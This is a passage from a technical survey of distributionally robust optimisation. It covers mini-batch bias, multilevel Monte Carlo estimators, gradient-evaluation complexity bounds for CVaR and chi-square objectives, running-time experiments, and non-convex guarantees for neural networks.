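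Which method has the better bound depends on what the modeller knows. If the size of the shift is known but not its direction, DRO has the advantage, because setting the radius to that size ensures that the ball contains the target. If the direction is known and the modeller badly underestimates the size, Li and colleagues find that robust satisficing can have the tighter bound, since it limits how fast losses grow at any distance, not only within a fixed radius. When the estimate is right or too high, the comparison is undecided. The proofs rely on Wasserstein distance and on losses that change gradually with the data, so they do not apply to reweighting. There, the nearest equivalent of a known shift size is a known smallest share, which lets the modeller set α directly.

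## Proofs of how many gradient evaluations are needed

Stochastic gradient descent solves ERM on large datasets with little computation. The ERM gradient is a plain average over the N training examples, so the gradient on a small random batch is correct on average, and the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy does not depend on N. In DRO, each example's weight depends on how its loss compares with all the others, so computing even one weight exactly requires all N losses. Solving the worst-case reweighting within the batch takes less computation, but the resulting gradient, called the mini-batch robust estimator, does not equal the full DRO gradient on average.

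### Why the batch gradient is biased

For the losses 1 to 10 used earlier, the true CVaR at α = 0.2 is 9.5. If we draw n examples at random, with replacement, and calculate CVaR on those alone, the result is too low on average. With n = 1, the worst fifth of the batch is the one example drawn, so the expected value is 5.5 and training on such batches is ERM. With n = 5, the worst fifth is the largest loss in the batch, which averages about 8.79. With n = 10, it is the two largest losses, and the expected value is about 9.09. With n = 100, the expected value is still only about 9.42.

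The weights show the same distortion. At n = 5, all the weight goes to the largest loss in the batch. Over many batches, the loss of 10 gets an average weight of 0.41, the loss of 9 gets 0.26, the loss of 8 gets 0.16 and the loss of 7 gets 0.09, while the other six get 0.08 in total. The correct weights are 0.5 for each of the two largest losses and zero for the rest. The average weights therefore decline gradually instead of dropping to zero outside the worst fifth. Taking more steps with batches of five averages out the noise but doesn't correct this error.

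Stochastic gradient descent on such batches still converges, but it minimises the batch objective instead of the true one. The batch objective is the expected robust loss of a random batch of size n. The mini-batch robust estimator is an unbiased estimate of this objective's gradient, so the remaining question is how much the batch objective differs from the true one.

### How fast the bias shrinks

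Levy and colleagues bound the number of gradient evaluations needed, assuming that the loss is convex in θ, lies between 0 and B, and changes by at most G per unit of distance in θ, and that θ stays in a region of diameter R. None of the bounds depends on the number of parameters.

The batch objective is never above the true one. The gap between them, the bias, is at most of order B/√(αn) for CVaR and B√((1 + ρ)(log n)/n) for the chi-square constraint, the same bounds that describe the effective sample size. For the chi-square penalty, the bias is at most of order B²/(λn), which shrinks much faster as n grows. With B = 1 and ignoring numerical constants, reducing these bounds to 0.01 takes a batch of 100,000 for CVaR at α = 0.1, about 740,000 for the constraint at ρ = 4.5, and 1,000 for the penalty at λ = 0.1.

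The penalty does better because its dual is smooth in the threshold η. Estimating η from a batch of n samples gives an error that shrinks like 1/√n. Near the minimum of the penalised dual, a small error in η raises the objective only in proportion to the square of that error. The CVaR dual has kinks, where the increase is proportional to the error itself. The bound for the constraint follows from the CVaR bound through the Kusuoka representation.

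All three bounds are tight, up to constants or logarithms, for losses that take only two values. Suppose the loss is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, so that CVaR at α = 0.1 is 1. In a batch of 100, the estimate of CVaR is the average of the ten largest losses. It falls below 1 when the batch contains fewer than ten losses of 1, but cannot rise above 1 when it contains more, so on average it is too low by about 0.12. If the losses are instead spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the estimate is too low by only 0.0045 on average.

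Levy and colleagues show that if neighbouring quantiles of the loss distribution never lie far apart, the bias is at most of order 1/n for every objective in the family, whatever the size of the uncertainty set, and even when the objective is the largest loss. For CVaR, the condition only has to hold near the cut-off. Real losses may well satisfy it approximately, in which case the batch sizes above are far larger than necessary.

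### From bias to total cost

The total number of gradient evaluations is the batch size n times the number of steps T. Plain stochastic gradient descent needs about (GR/ε)² steps to bring the batch objective within ε of its minimum, however large the batches are. With G = R = B = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 steps. The total is then 10⁹ evaluations for CVaR at α = 0.1, with a batch size of 100,000, and about 7.4 × 10⁹ for the constraint at ρ = 4.5. A method that reads all N examples at every step would use 10¹⁰ on a million examples, so in the worst case the batches save very little.

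Larger batches should help, because they make the gradient less noisy. Levy and colleagues prove that the variance of the mini-batch robust estimator is at most of order G²/(αn) for CVaR and G²(1 + B/λ)/n for the penalty. They replace one example in the batch with another and bound how much the weights change. If one loss rises and the others stay the same, its weight rises and no other weight does. Since the weights sum to one, the total change is exactly twice the change in that one weight, which limits how much a single example can affect the gradient.

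When gradient estimates have low variance, Nesterov's accelerated gradient method can take fewer, longer steps, but it needs a smooth objective. The penalised objective is smooth if the individual losses are. Adding a small Kullback-Leibler penalty makes the CVaR objective smooth too, and changes its value by at most about ε. The number of steps then falls from order ε⁻² to order ε⁻¹ or fewer.

For the chi-square penalty with λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, about 100 steps with batches of 1,000 satisfy both the bias bound and the variance bound, for a total of order 10⁵ gradient evaluations. For CVaR, the bias bound still requires batches of 100,000, so the total is of order 10⁷ unless the quantile condition holds and permits smaller batches. The mini-batch method for CVaR falls short of its best possible rate because of bias, not noise.

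### Multilevel Monte Carlo

A large batch removes the bias but is expensive. Multilevel Monte Carlo gets the average result of a large batch while usually drawing a small one. Levy and colleagues adapt a version by Blanchet and Glynn. One call of the estimator works as follows:

1. Fix a small batch size n₀ and a largest size n = 2^m × n₀.
2. Draw a random level J, equal to 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, with the leftover probability on the last level m.
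3. Draw 2^J × n₀ examples and compute the robust gradient three times: on all of them, on the first half and on the second half.
4. The correction is the gradient on all of them minus the average of the two half-batch gradients. Divide it by the probability of the level J.
5. Add the result to the robust gradient on the first n₀ examples.

The correction at each level estimates how much the batch objective's gradient changes when the batch size doubles. Dividing it by the level's probability compensates for how rarely that level is drawn. The estimator's expected value therefore includes every change, from n₀ to 2n₀, from 2n₀ to 4n₀ and so on, and equals the expected gradient for a batch of size n.

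This calculation shows the arithmetic with values in place of gradients. When α = 0.2, n₀ = 5 and J = 1, there are ten examples. If the first five have losses 10, 9, 3, 2 and 1 and the other five have losses 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, CVaR is 10 on the first half, 8 on the second half and 9.5 on all ten. The correction is CVaR on all ten minus the average of the two halves, or 9.5 − 9 = 0.5. This level has probability 1/2, so the correction is doubled and added to the first half's CVaR, which gives an estimate of 10 + 1 = 11. If the losses of 10 and 9 had fallen into different halves, the correction would have been zero, because splitting a batch changes the average CVaR only when its worst examples are unevenly divided.

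The expected number of examples is n₀(1 + log₂(n/n₀)). With n₀ = 5 and ten levels, the largest batch has 5,120 examples, but the average draw is 55. This sampling adds noise, because the largest batch is drawn only once in 512 calls on average and its correction is then multiplied by 512. For CVaR and the penalty, the mean square of the correction falls in proportion to 1/2^J, while dividing by the probability and averaging over levels multiplies it by about 2^J. These factors cancel, so each level contributes about the same amount and the total grows only with the number of levels, log₂(n/n₀).

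Plain stochastic gradient descent with this estimator reaches error ε at a cost of order α⁻¹ε⁻² for CVaR and λ⁻¹ε⁻² for the penalty, up to logarithms. It needs neither smooth losses nor the quantile condition. (In Levy and colleagues' experiments the extra noise nevertheless made it slower than well-tuned mini-batches.)

*Convex Optimization Is Free When Accuracy Is Expensive* (Paing and Jacot, 2026) studies randomised estimators of this kind for convex problems in general, but does not consider DRO. In its setting, computing a gradient with error δ takes δ^(−γ) units of computation. At γ = 2, the whole optimisation takes computation of order ε⁻² times a squared logarithm, the same form as the CVaR bound. Above γ = 2, it takes no more computation than one gradient at the required accuracy, up to a factor that depends only on γ.

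### The costs side by side

A stochastic method can avoid the bias by using CVaR's dual form, which is an ordinary average minimised over θ and η, so a single random example gives an unbiased gradient for both. However, whenever the loss exceeds the threshold, the gradient is 1/α times as large as ERM's. The number of steps grows with the square of the gradient's size, so the method needs on the order of α⁻²ε⁻² gradient evaluations.

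Another approach treats the problem as a game, with one stochastic update for the model and one for the adversary's weights. The adversary has N weights to adjust, so the bound depends on N again.

The table gives the leading terms for N = 1,000,000, α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, ρ = 4.5 and ε = 0.01. ERM needs ε⁻² = 10,000 gradient evaluations for the same accuracy.

| Method | CVaR | Chi-square penalty | Chi-square constraint |
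|---|---|---|---|
| All N examples at every step | Nε⁻² = 10¹⁰ | Nε⁻² = 10¹⁰ | Nε⁻² = 10¹⁰ |
| Stochastic primal-dual game | Nε⁻² = 10¹⁰ | – | Nρε⁻² = 4.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Stochastic descent on the dual | α⁻²ε⁻² = 10⁶ | λ⁻²ε⁻² = 10⁶ | no guarantee |
| Multilevel estimator | α⁻¹ε⁻² = 10⁵ | λ⁻¹ε⁻² = 10⁵ | ρε⁻³ = 4.5 × 10⁶ |
| Lower bound | α⁻¹ε⁻² = 10⁵ | λ⁻¹ε⁻² = 10⁵ | ρε⁻² = 4.5 × 10⁴ |

These figures omit G, R, B, the logarithms and an unspecified numerical constant, and the omissions are not harmless. The full bound for CVaR with the multilevel estimator is of order

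((GR + B)²/(αε²)) × log²(B²/(αε²)).

With G = R = B = 1, the extra factors come to about 530, which raises the multilevel method's 10⁵ to 5 × 10⁷. The full-batch method has no such logarithms, so its disadvantage is nearer to 200-fold than to the 100,000-fold in the table, before counting the numerical constant. For the blond men of the hair-colour dataset, with N = 162,770 and α = 0.0085, the multilevel method is better by a factor of αN ≈ 1,387 in the leading terms, but the logarithms and constants reduce this by a factor of about 780, leaving a proven advantage of less than twofold.

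The primal-dual game's bound for the constraint is (1 + ρN)ε⁻² gradient evaluations, which is very large in the table because ρ is large there. When ρ is of order 1/N, the bound is close to ERM's. Small radii such as 5/N are used to reduce overfitting, and at that radius the game needs only about six times as many gradient evaluations as ERM.

### Why the hard chi-square constraint costs more

For CVaR and the chi-square penalty, the variance of the mini-batch robust estimator falls as the batch grows. Levy and colleagues show that it need not fall for the hard chi-square constraint, because for every batch size n there is some distribution and model for which the variance is at least of order ρ.

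A small construction with ρ = 0.1 and n = 100 shows how this can happen. One example in a hundred has a loss of 1, and the rest are split evenly between losses of 0 and one millionth. About 37 per cent of batches contain no loss of 1. In those batches the adversary can only exploit the difference of a millionth, so it raises the share of the slightly worse half from 0.5 to about 0.72. In a batch with one loss of 1, it uses the radius to put more weight on that example instead, and the share of the slightly worse half is about 0.47. If the gradients of the two halves point in opposite directions, the presence of a single example can therefore change the estimate greatly. The change is just as large when n = 10,000 and one example in ten thousand has a loss of 1.

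This cannot happen under a penalty, because a gain of a millionth is too small to justify the divergence it requires. The constraint does not penalise divergence within the radius, so the adversary uses all the divergence allowed, however small the gain. The multilevel estimator's corrections may then fail to shrink with the level while the factor 2^J keeps growing, so the noise has no useful bound.

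Solving the penalised problem and searching for the right λ avoids this difficulty. Stochastic gradient descent can minimise the penalised value plus λρ over θ and λ together, using multilevel estimates of both gradients. The search can be limited to λ between ε/(2ρ) and B/ρ. Above B/ρ, the term λρ alone exceeds the largest possible loss, and excluding values below ε/(2ρ) changes the minimum by at most ε/2.

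Running the descent over this whole range at once gives a bound of order ε⁻⁵ gradient evaluations, worse than the ε⁻⁴ of plain mini-batches, because the estimates are noisiest at small λ while the step size has to suit the large values too. Levy and colleagues therefore divide the range into intervals whose upper end is twice the lower end, solve the problem separately on each, and keep the solution with the lowest estimated robust loss. With B = 1, ρ = 4.5 and ε = 0.01, the range runs from about 0.0011 to 0.22, which takes about eight intervals. Each interval needs on the order of 1/(λε²) gradient evaluations, so the one with the smallest λ needs about as many as all the others together. There λ is about ε/(2ρ), so the total is of order ρε⁻³.

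The extra factor of 1/ε, compared with the penalty, therefore arises because the bound must cover problems in which the best λ is tiny. In the ten-loss example at ρ = 1, the best λ is 1, a tenth of the largest loss, and a modeller who knew this in advance could solve the penalised problem with fewer gradient evaluations. Tuning λ directly, as Levy and colleagues suggest for other reasons, avoids the extra factor.

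### Lower bounds and an open gap

No method that draws one random example per query can improve on the CVaR and penalty rates by more than logarithmic factors. For CVaR, Levy and colleagues prove this using the loss θs, where θ is a single parameter and s is an outcome that is occasionally non-zero. They construct two distributions of s that are hard to tell apart from samples, but no θ is within ε of the best for both. Changing the probability of a non-zero s from α to roughly α(1 + ε) is enough to change CVaR by ε, and distinguishing those two probabilities takes on the order of α⁻¹ε⁻² samples. The bound holds even if each query reveals the example's whole loss function rather than its value and gradient at one point.

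The penalty bound is weaker. Its proof uses a hard convex function that queries reveal only when a rare outcome, with probability λ/(GR), occurs. Only a small share of queries are therefore informative, and about ε⁻² informative queries are necessary. The number of parameters in the construction also grows like ε⁻² times a logarithm, so the bound does not rule out faster methods for small models.

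For the hard constraint, Duchi and Namkoong's lower bound is ρε⁻² gradient evaluations, a factor of 1/ε below the ρε⁻³ that the best method needs. Levy and colleagues left this gap open but remarked that ρε⁻³ could be optimal only in high dimensions. A cutting-plane method, which repeatedly discards part of the parameter space, needs roughly ρ²d²ε⁻² evaluations for d parameters. This is fewer than ρε⁻³ when ρd² is below 1/ε, which at ρ = 4.5 and ε = 0.01 means four parameters or fewer.

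The gap still appears to be open. Carmon and Hausler (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration*, list ρε⁻³ as the rate of the multilevel approach, and their own faster method depends on N. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Constrained DRO with a Complexity Independent of Sample Size*, prove an optimal rate for convex losses under a hard constraint with a constant batch size, but for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The closest later work is *Nearly Optimal Lp Risk Minimization* (2024), which studies the average loss plus a multiple of the typical excess above it. With p = 2, that excess is a root mean square, much as in the chi-square dual, and a direct stochastic method would need on the order of ε⁻⁶ evaluations. The paper tries to reduce this number, but its objective is not the chi-square ball.

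### Faster methods for a fixed dataset

The lower bounds above assume that each query returns a fresh random example. A training set is finite, and an algorithm can choose which example to query, return to it later and store the results. The bounds for methods that do this depend on N, but their dependence on ε is much weaker.

Carmon and Hausler's method repeatedly solves the problem inside a small ball of parameters. The ball's radius r is about ε/(2G log N), so no loss can change by more than a fraction of ε within it, and the worst-case weights at the centre remain good sampling weights throughout. Computing them takes one pass over the data. The algorithm then draws examples in proportion to these weights and multiplies each gradient by a factor that corrects for the change in that example's weight from its value at the centre. For a general divergence these factors could be huge, so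 Carmon and Hausler add a small entropy term that keeps them bounded. They also use the fact that the best threshold changes by no more than the losses do.

An acceleration scheme needs about (R/r)^(2/3) balls to cross the parameter region, whereas steps of length r would need R/r. With G = R = 1, N = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01, these numbers are about 200 and 2,760. The total number of gradient evaluations is Nε^(−2/3) + ε⁻² up to logarithms, for CVaR, the chi-square uncertainty set and any other uncertainty set of this kind, whatever its size. If the losses are also slightly smooth, the second term falls to √N ε⁻¹. The logarithms matter in this example, because the first term amounts to 22 passes over the data, but each of the 200 balls needs at least one pass.

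Other methods use variance reduction. The algorithm stores the last gradient it computed for each example and uses fresh evaluations only to correct the stored total. As θ converges, the corrections and the noise shrink. For ERM with smooth losses and a strongly convex objective, one that curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola, the number of gradient evaluations then grows only with log(1/ε). This result doesn't carry over directly to the robust objective, because CVaR weights can jump when two losses swap ranks. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction* (2023) shows that a strongly convex penalty on the weights removes the jumps and makes the objective differentiable.

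That paper belongs to a line of work by Mehta and co-authors on spectral risk measures. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of the losses in which each weight is fixed by the loss's rank, and larger losses get larger weights. CVaR is the case in which the weights are zero up to the cut-off and equal above it. *Stochastic Optimization for Spectral Risk Measures* (2022) introduced a variance-reduced algorithm whose logarithmic rate is proven only for a heavy penalty. The 2023 algorithm, Prospect, has a proven logarithmic rate for any positive penalty, but for light penalties the bound contains terms in N³.

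Mehta, Diakonikolas and Harchaoui (2024), in *DRAGO*, get rid of those terms and allow any closed, convex set of weights. Their algorithm keeps tables of past losses, weights and gradients. At each step it estimates the weighted gradient from the tables plus a random block of b examples, moves θ, refreshes one block of the tables in a fixed rotation, and then updates the weights in the same manner. An extra term in the θ update pulls it towards several recent values, which keeps errors in the weights from amplifying errors in θ. The number of gradient evaluations is of order

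[N + bκL/μ + N√(NG²/(μν))] × log(1/ε),

where κ is the largest likelihood ratio in the set (1/α for CVaR), L measures the smoothness of the losses, μ is the strength of a squared-norm regulariser on θ, and ν is the strength of the penalty on the weights. The chi-square penalty λD(q) corresponds to ν = λN if one measures its curvature in the ordinary Euclidean norm, so the N under the root cancels and leaves √(G²/(μλ)).

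The formula also covers plain CVaR, which has no penalty. Adding a penalty λD(q) changes the value by at most λ(1/α − 1)/2, so adding one with λ proportional to ε is harmless, but the root then grows like 1/√ε. If θ has no regulariser either, adding one with μ proportional to ε is also harmless, and the root grows like 1/ε. *Efficient Methods for Min-Max Optimization with Dual-Linear Coupling* (Mehta, Diakonikolas and Harchaoui, 2025) proves rates of these three kinds, log(1/ε), 1/√ε and 1/ε, in one framework. Its algorithm uses the fact that the DRO objective is linear in the weights, though not in θ. General-purpose min-max solvers don't use this and can need a number of operations that grows with N². The algorithm also chooses how often to sample each example according to how steep or curved its loss is. When neither side of the problem is strongly convex, it improves on recent variance-reduced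 methods by a factor of up to √N.

*SOREL* (2024) gives a stochastic algorithm for spectral risks without the smoothing penalty and claims a nearly optimal rate in ε. *Extracting Dual Solutions via Primal Optimizers* (2024) finds the adversary's weights rather than the model. These weights show which examples make up the worst case. For CVaR, finding them takes on the order of α⁻¹ε⁻² + N evaluations, compared with Nε⁻² for earlier methods. With the settings of the cost table, that is about a million evaluations instead of ten billion.

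### When each kind of method is cheaper

DRAGO's comparison of methods lists the mini-batch bounds for Levy and colleagues instead of the better multilevel ones, and for Carmon and Hausler it has a term in N^(3/4) where their result for divergence balls has √N. The table below uses the better bounds, for N = 1,000,000, α = 0.1 and smooth losses with G = L = R = B = 1. The last column is for a slightly different problem, since DRAGO's logarithmic rate needs a regulariser and a penalty, here μ = λ = 0.1. Only that column includes logarithms.

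| Error ε | Multilevel: α⁻¹ε⁻² | Ball method: Nε^(−2/3) + √N ε⁻¹ | DRAGO: about 11N log(1/ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁷ | 5.1 × 10⁷ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 7.6 × 10⁷ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁹ | 4.7 × 10⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁸ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁸ |

For CVaR, the ball method needs fewer gradient evaluations than the multilevel method when αN, the number of examples in the tail, is below ε^(−4/3). This limit is about 460 examples at ε = 0.01 and 10,000 at ε = 0.001. This fits Carmon and Hausler's observation that the multilevel method has no advantage over full batches when 1/α or ρ approaches N, since the tail then holds only a few examples. For the hard constraint, the ball method needs fewer evaluations when N/ρ is below ε^(−7/3), which is about 46,000 at ε = 0.01 and ten million at ε = 0.001, so it is the better method in far more cases than for CVaR.

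DRAGO's column leaves out some of the computation and the memory it needs. Each step also updates all N weights, which doesn't count as a gradient evaluation, so Mehta and colleagues suggest blocks of N/d examples, where d is the number of parameters, to balance the two kinds of work. DRAGO also stores a table of gradients with N × d entries. That is a billion numbers for a million examples and a thousand parameters, and the table for a large neural network would be too large to store.

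There is also a limit to how small ε needs to be, because the training set's CVaR has a sampling error of order B/√(αN), about 0.003 in the table's setting. Minimising the training objective much more precisely than that mostly fits the model to the sample. At this accuracy, the multilevel method's α⁻¹ε⁻² gradient evaluations equal N, or one pass over the data, ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas the ball method takes about 46 passes. So for CVaR, the methods that depend on N are useful mainly when somebody needs the exact minimiser, as in a portfolio problem whose scenarios are the whole problem rather than a sample.

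The comparison is reversed for the chi-square constraint. Its sampling error is of order √(ρ/N). To reach that accuracy with ρ = 4.5, the multilevel method with its search over λ needs about 470 passes and the ball method about 60, again ignoring logarithmic factors. If someone improved the multilevel method to match the lower bound of ρε⁻², it would need a single pass.

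## Measured running times, and methods for neural networks

The bounds on gradient evaluations are for the worst case and omit constants, so they poorly predict how long a particular training run takes. Levy and colleagues measured running times on two image-classification tasks. Small batches worked much better than expected from the bias bounds. The multilevel estimator has the best bounds for CVaR and the chi-square penalty, but it was slower than plain mini-batches.

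### Linear classifiers on fixed features

Levy and colleagues tested the methods on two tasks. The first was to recognise digits, using 60,000 handwritten images from the MNIST dataset and 600 typed ones. The second was to classify images from ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. For each task, they took fixed output features from a neural network already trained with ERM and trained only a linear classifier on them, with the logarithmic loss. They then counted the epochs (N gradient evaluations each) a method needed to bring the robust training loss within 2 per cent of the lowest value any run reached. A dash marks a setting without a reported figure.

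| Task and objective | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 500 | n = 5,000 | Full batch | Full batch relative to best mini-batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CVaR, α = 0.1 | 20 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 245 | 27 times |
| ImageNet, constraint, ρ = 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 160 | 32 times |
| ImageNet, penalty, λ = 0.4 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 180 | 36 times |
| Digits, CVaR, α = 0.02 | – | 189 | 115 | 193 | 1,035 | 9 times |
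| Digits, constraint, ρ = 1 | – | not reached | 74 | 60 | 570 | 9.5 times |
| Digits, penalty, λ = 0.05 | not reached | 107 | 104 | 131 | 1,680 | 16 times |

The full-batch method takes one step per epoch, so for the penalty on ImageNet it took 180 steps, compared with about 1,200 for batches of 5,000. But each full-batch step uses as many gradient evaluations as 240 steps with batches of 5,000. The total work on ImageNet hardly changes as the batch size rises from 50 to 5,000, because the best step size grows in proportion (from 0.001 to 0.1 for the penalty) and fewer steps are needed. This agrees with the variance bound. Beyond 5,000 the best step size levels off, and batches of 50,000 needed 22 epochs instead of five.

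Elapsed time gives a different ranking. These are the figures for the penalty on ImageNet, on four server processors:

| Batch size | Minutes per epoch | Epochs | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 7 | 850 |
| 50 | 23 | 5 | 116 |
| 500 | 5.9 | 5 | 29 |
| 5,000 | 3.3 | 5 | 16.5 |
| 50,000 | 2.2 | 22 | 50 |
| Full batch | 2.1 | 180 | 380 |

Batches of 10 took more than twice as long as the full-batch method, although they needed about 26 times fewer gradient evaluations. Small batches leave little work to run in parallel, and every step adds a fixed amount of time for logging and for the Python interpreter. Even at the best batch size, gradient evaluations fell 36-fold but running time fell only 23-fold. On the digits, running time fell from 37 minutes to 4.4 minutes.

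### Why small batches were good enough

For CVaR at α = 0.1 and batches of 10, the bias bound B/√(αn) equals B, the largest possible loss, so the bound is uninformative. Yet training with such batches on ImageNet reached a robust loss within 2 per cent of the best. Either the batch objective is much closer to the true one than the bound suggests, or the two objectives differ greatly but have nearly the same minimiser.

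To find out, Levy and colleagues took the models they had trained with batches of 10 and estimated the batch objective for various batch sizes n, averaging over 50,000 random batches. The gap was large for small batches, which rules out the first explanation. Except with the chi-square constraint on the digits, it shrank in proportion to 1/n, as expected if neighbouring quantiles of the losses are close together. They suggest, but did not test, that the bias may be nearly the same for all models, which would lower the objective without changing which model is best.

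The ten-loss example shows when this would fail. With α = 0.2 and batches of five, the batch objective for the losses 1 to 10 is 8.79, while the true CVaR is 9.5. A change to the model that lowers every loss by 0.5 lowers both values by 0.5, so the bias doesn't affect the comparison. But for a model with a loss of 9 on every example, the batch objective has no bias. This model has a lower true CVaR than the original (9 against 9.5) but a higher batch objective (9 against 8.79). Small batches can therefore rank models wrongly when their losses differ in spread. The robust loss logged from small batches is also too low, even if the resulting model is good.

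The multilevel estimator was slow because it is noisier than plain mini-batches and had no better rate to offset the noise. Plain mini-batches match its rate when the losses are smooth and, for CVaR, the bias falls quickly, and both conditions held in these experiments. With a smallest batch of 10, the multilevel estimator did not come within 2 per cent of the best penalised loss in 30 epochs on ImageNet or 300 on the digits.

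A practitioner may not even need to get that close to the optimum. For CVaR on the digits, the models trained with mini-batches performed best on test data before epoch 50, whereas the training objective took at least 115 epochs to converge.

The experiments don't show how these methods behave on a deep network, because the training problem was convex and the features were fixed. Each gradient also took very little computation, which is why batches of thousands were practical on four processors.

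### What changes when the whole network is trained

The bias and variance bounds for mini-batches still hold for neural networks, because they concern the losses of one fixed model and do not require convexity. The convergence guarantees do require convexity, so they no longer apply. Finding the global minimum of a non-convex function is intractable in general, so the non-convex theory covers only finding an ε-stationary point, where the gradient of the robust loss has length at most ε.

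This weakens DRO's guarantees. The robust loss R(θ) of the trained network still bounds its expected loss under every distribution in the uncertainty set. But DRO's worst case is guaranteed to be no higher than ERM's only if DRO finds the minimum of R. If training reaches only a stationary point, the network can have a higher robust loss than one trained with ERM.

The accuracy ε also has a different meaning for non-convex losses, so comparing against the convex rates would be unfair. The baseline for DRO on neural networks is the best possible rate for ordinary stochastic training on smooth non-convex losses, which is ε⁻⁴ gradient evaluations.

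Batch size becomes a practical constraint. With α = 0.02 and n = 128, a batch contains on average 2.56 examples from the worst fiftieth of the data. About 7.5 per cent of batches contain none, and 27 per cent contain at most one. CVaR computed within such a batch gives weights of 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22 to the three largest losses and zero to the other 125. A batch needs 500 examples to contain, on average, ten from the worst fiftieth.

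Levy and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how many tail examples a batch needs. On the digits, CVaR took 189 epochs with one expected tail example per batch and 115 with ten. On ImageNet, it took 20 epochs with one and 10 with five. These were linear classifiers, and a network that is still learning its features may need more tail examples per batch.

Larger batches usually have to be split across several devices. Each example's weight depends on all the losses in the batch, so the devices must exchange losses after the forward pass, which computes them, and before the backward pass, which computes the gradients. The exchange involves only one number per example, but it adds a point at which every device waits for the slowest. If each device instead reweights only its own examples, the bias is that of the smaller batch on each device. In the ten-loss example at α = 0.2, if two devices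 hold five losses each and one has both the 10 and the 9, the other gives its loss of 8 the weight that should go to the 9.

The dual form avoids the exchange if the threshold η is trained as one more parameter, because each example's gradient then depends only on its own loss and the current η. The usual way of splitting a batch works unchanged. The dual form also removes the bias, but it makes the gradients noisier. Most of the algorithms with guarantees for neural networks use this form.

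### Guarantees for the penalised objective

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that training can reach an ε-stationary point of the chi-square penalised objective with on the order of ε⁻⁴ gradient evaluations, the same rate as ERM. Their method minimises the dual over θ and η together, using a batch size that doesn't depend on ε. At the best η, the dual's gradient in θ equals the gradient of the robust loss, so a point where the dual's gradients in θ and η are both small is also nearly stationary for the original problem.

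The chi-square dual is hard to minimise because it squares the amount by which a loss exceeds the threshold. A loss that grows like θ² becomes an objective that grows like θ⁴, whose curvature has no upper limit, and the gradient noise can also grow without limit. Fixed step sizes that work near the minimum can then be far too large elsewhere. Jin and colleagues show that both curvature and noise stay below a constant plus a term that grows with the gradient. They keep a running average of recent gradients, which reduces the noise, and take a step of fixed length in its direction, however large the gradient is.

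The rate omits the bound's strong dependence on the penalty λ. For small λ, the bound grows like λ⁻³, compared with λ⁻¹ in the best convex bound. Jin and colleagues say that better bounds in λ may be possible.

CVaR needs a further step, because its dual has a kink at the threshold. Jin and colleagues replace the hard cut-off with a smooth one, in which the likelihood ratio is

eᵗ / (1 − α + αeᵗ), with t = (ℓ − η)/λ.

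At α = 0.02 and λ = 0.1, a loss equal to η has a ratio of 1. The ratio reaches 25 when the loss exceeds η by about 0.39, and approaches the usual cap of 50 for larger losses. As λ falls towards zero, the solution approaches that of ordinary CVaR. Plain stochastic gradient descent then achieves a rate of ε⁻⁴, but the bound also contains a factor of α⁻³, which is 125,000 at α = 0.02.

Jin and colleagues tested both methods on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, training all its layers with batches of 128. The tasks were to estimate age from the more than 160,000 face photographs in AFAD-Full, and to classify small images from CIFAR-10 into ten classes. They made the CIFAR-10 classes unequal in size by removing a different share of each, which left about 35,000 images. With the chi-square penalty on the age task, ordinary stochastic gradient descent had not converged after 100 epochs, while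 gradient descent with fixed-length steps converged after 25. Training directly on CVaR gave loss curves full of spikes, and training on the smoothed version ended with a clearly lower CVaR on both tasks.

With the chi-square penalty, changing only the optimiser also raised test accuracy on the worst class of the unbalanced CIFAR-10 set from 44.8 to 49.8 per cent. Experiments that compare DRO with ERM may therefore partly measure how well each was optimised.

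### Guarantees for the hard constraint

The hard constraint is much more difficult. *Large-Scale Non-convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves a rate of ε^(−3k*−5) for the family of divergences with exponent k, where k* = k/(k − 1). The rate is ε⁻¹¹ for chi-square and ε⁻⁹ for a smoothed form of CVaR. At ε = 0.1, the leading terms are 10¹¹ for the chi-square constraint and 10⁴ for ERM.

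As in the convex case, problems are hard when the best λ is close to zero. The dual contains the squared excess divided by 2λ, so its curvature becomes very large there. Zhang and colleagues keep the hard constraint but add a small penalty λ₀, which prevents the dual variable from falling below λ₀ and changes the value by at most 2λ₀ρ. To keep this error within ε, they set λ₀ = ε/(8ρ). A smaller ε therefore makes the objective harder to minimise, and the number of steps grows like ε⁻⁵. Each step also needs a batch of order ε⁻⁶ to estimate the best λ and η closely enough.

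The algorithm alternates between a gradient step on the model parameters θ and a Frank-Wolfe step on the two dual variables, λ and η. The Frank-Wolfe step finds the corner of their permitted range towards which the objective falls fastest and moves part of the way there, so both variables stay within the range.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with CIFAR-10 unbalanced in the same proportions. Accuracy on the worst class was 47.1 per cent with ERM, 49.4 with the constraint and 49.5 with a penalty with fixed λ. Average accuracy over the ten classes was 72.9 per cent with ERM, 73.5 with the constraint and 72.7 with the penalty. Zhang and colleagues describe both robust methods as better than ERM on the three weakest classes, but the penalty did worse than ERM on another weak class (52.7 per cent against 54.0). The gain on the worst class is about half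 what Jin and colleagues obtained by changing the optimiser, though they used a different network.

These runs used batches of 128, whereas the theorem at ε = 0.1 requires batches of the order of a million. The experiment shows that the algorithm can work with practical settings, but the proof does not apply to those settings.

For a Kullback-Leibler constraint, Qi and colleagues report a nearly optimal rate for non-convex losses with a constant batch size. Zhang and colleagues object that this method needs exponential computation. Both may be right, because the Kullback-Leibler dual contains exp(loss/λ), and a rate stated only in ε can omit constants that large.

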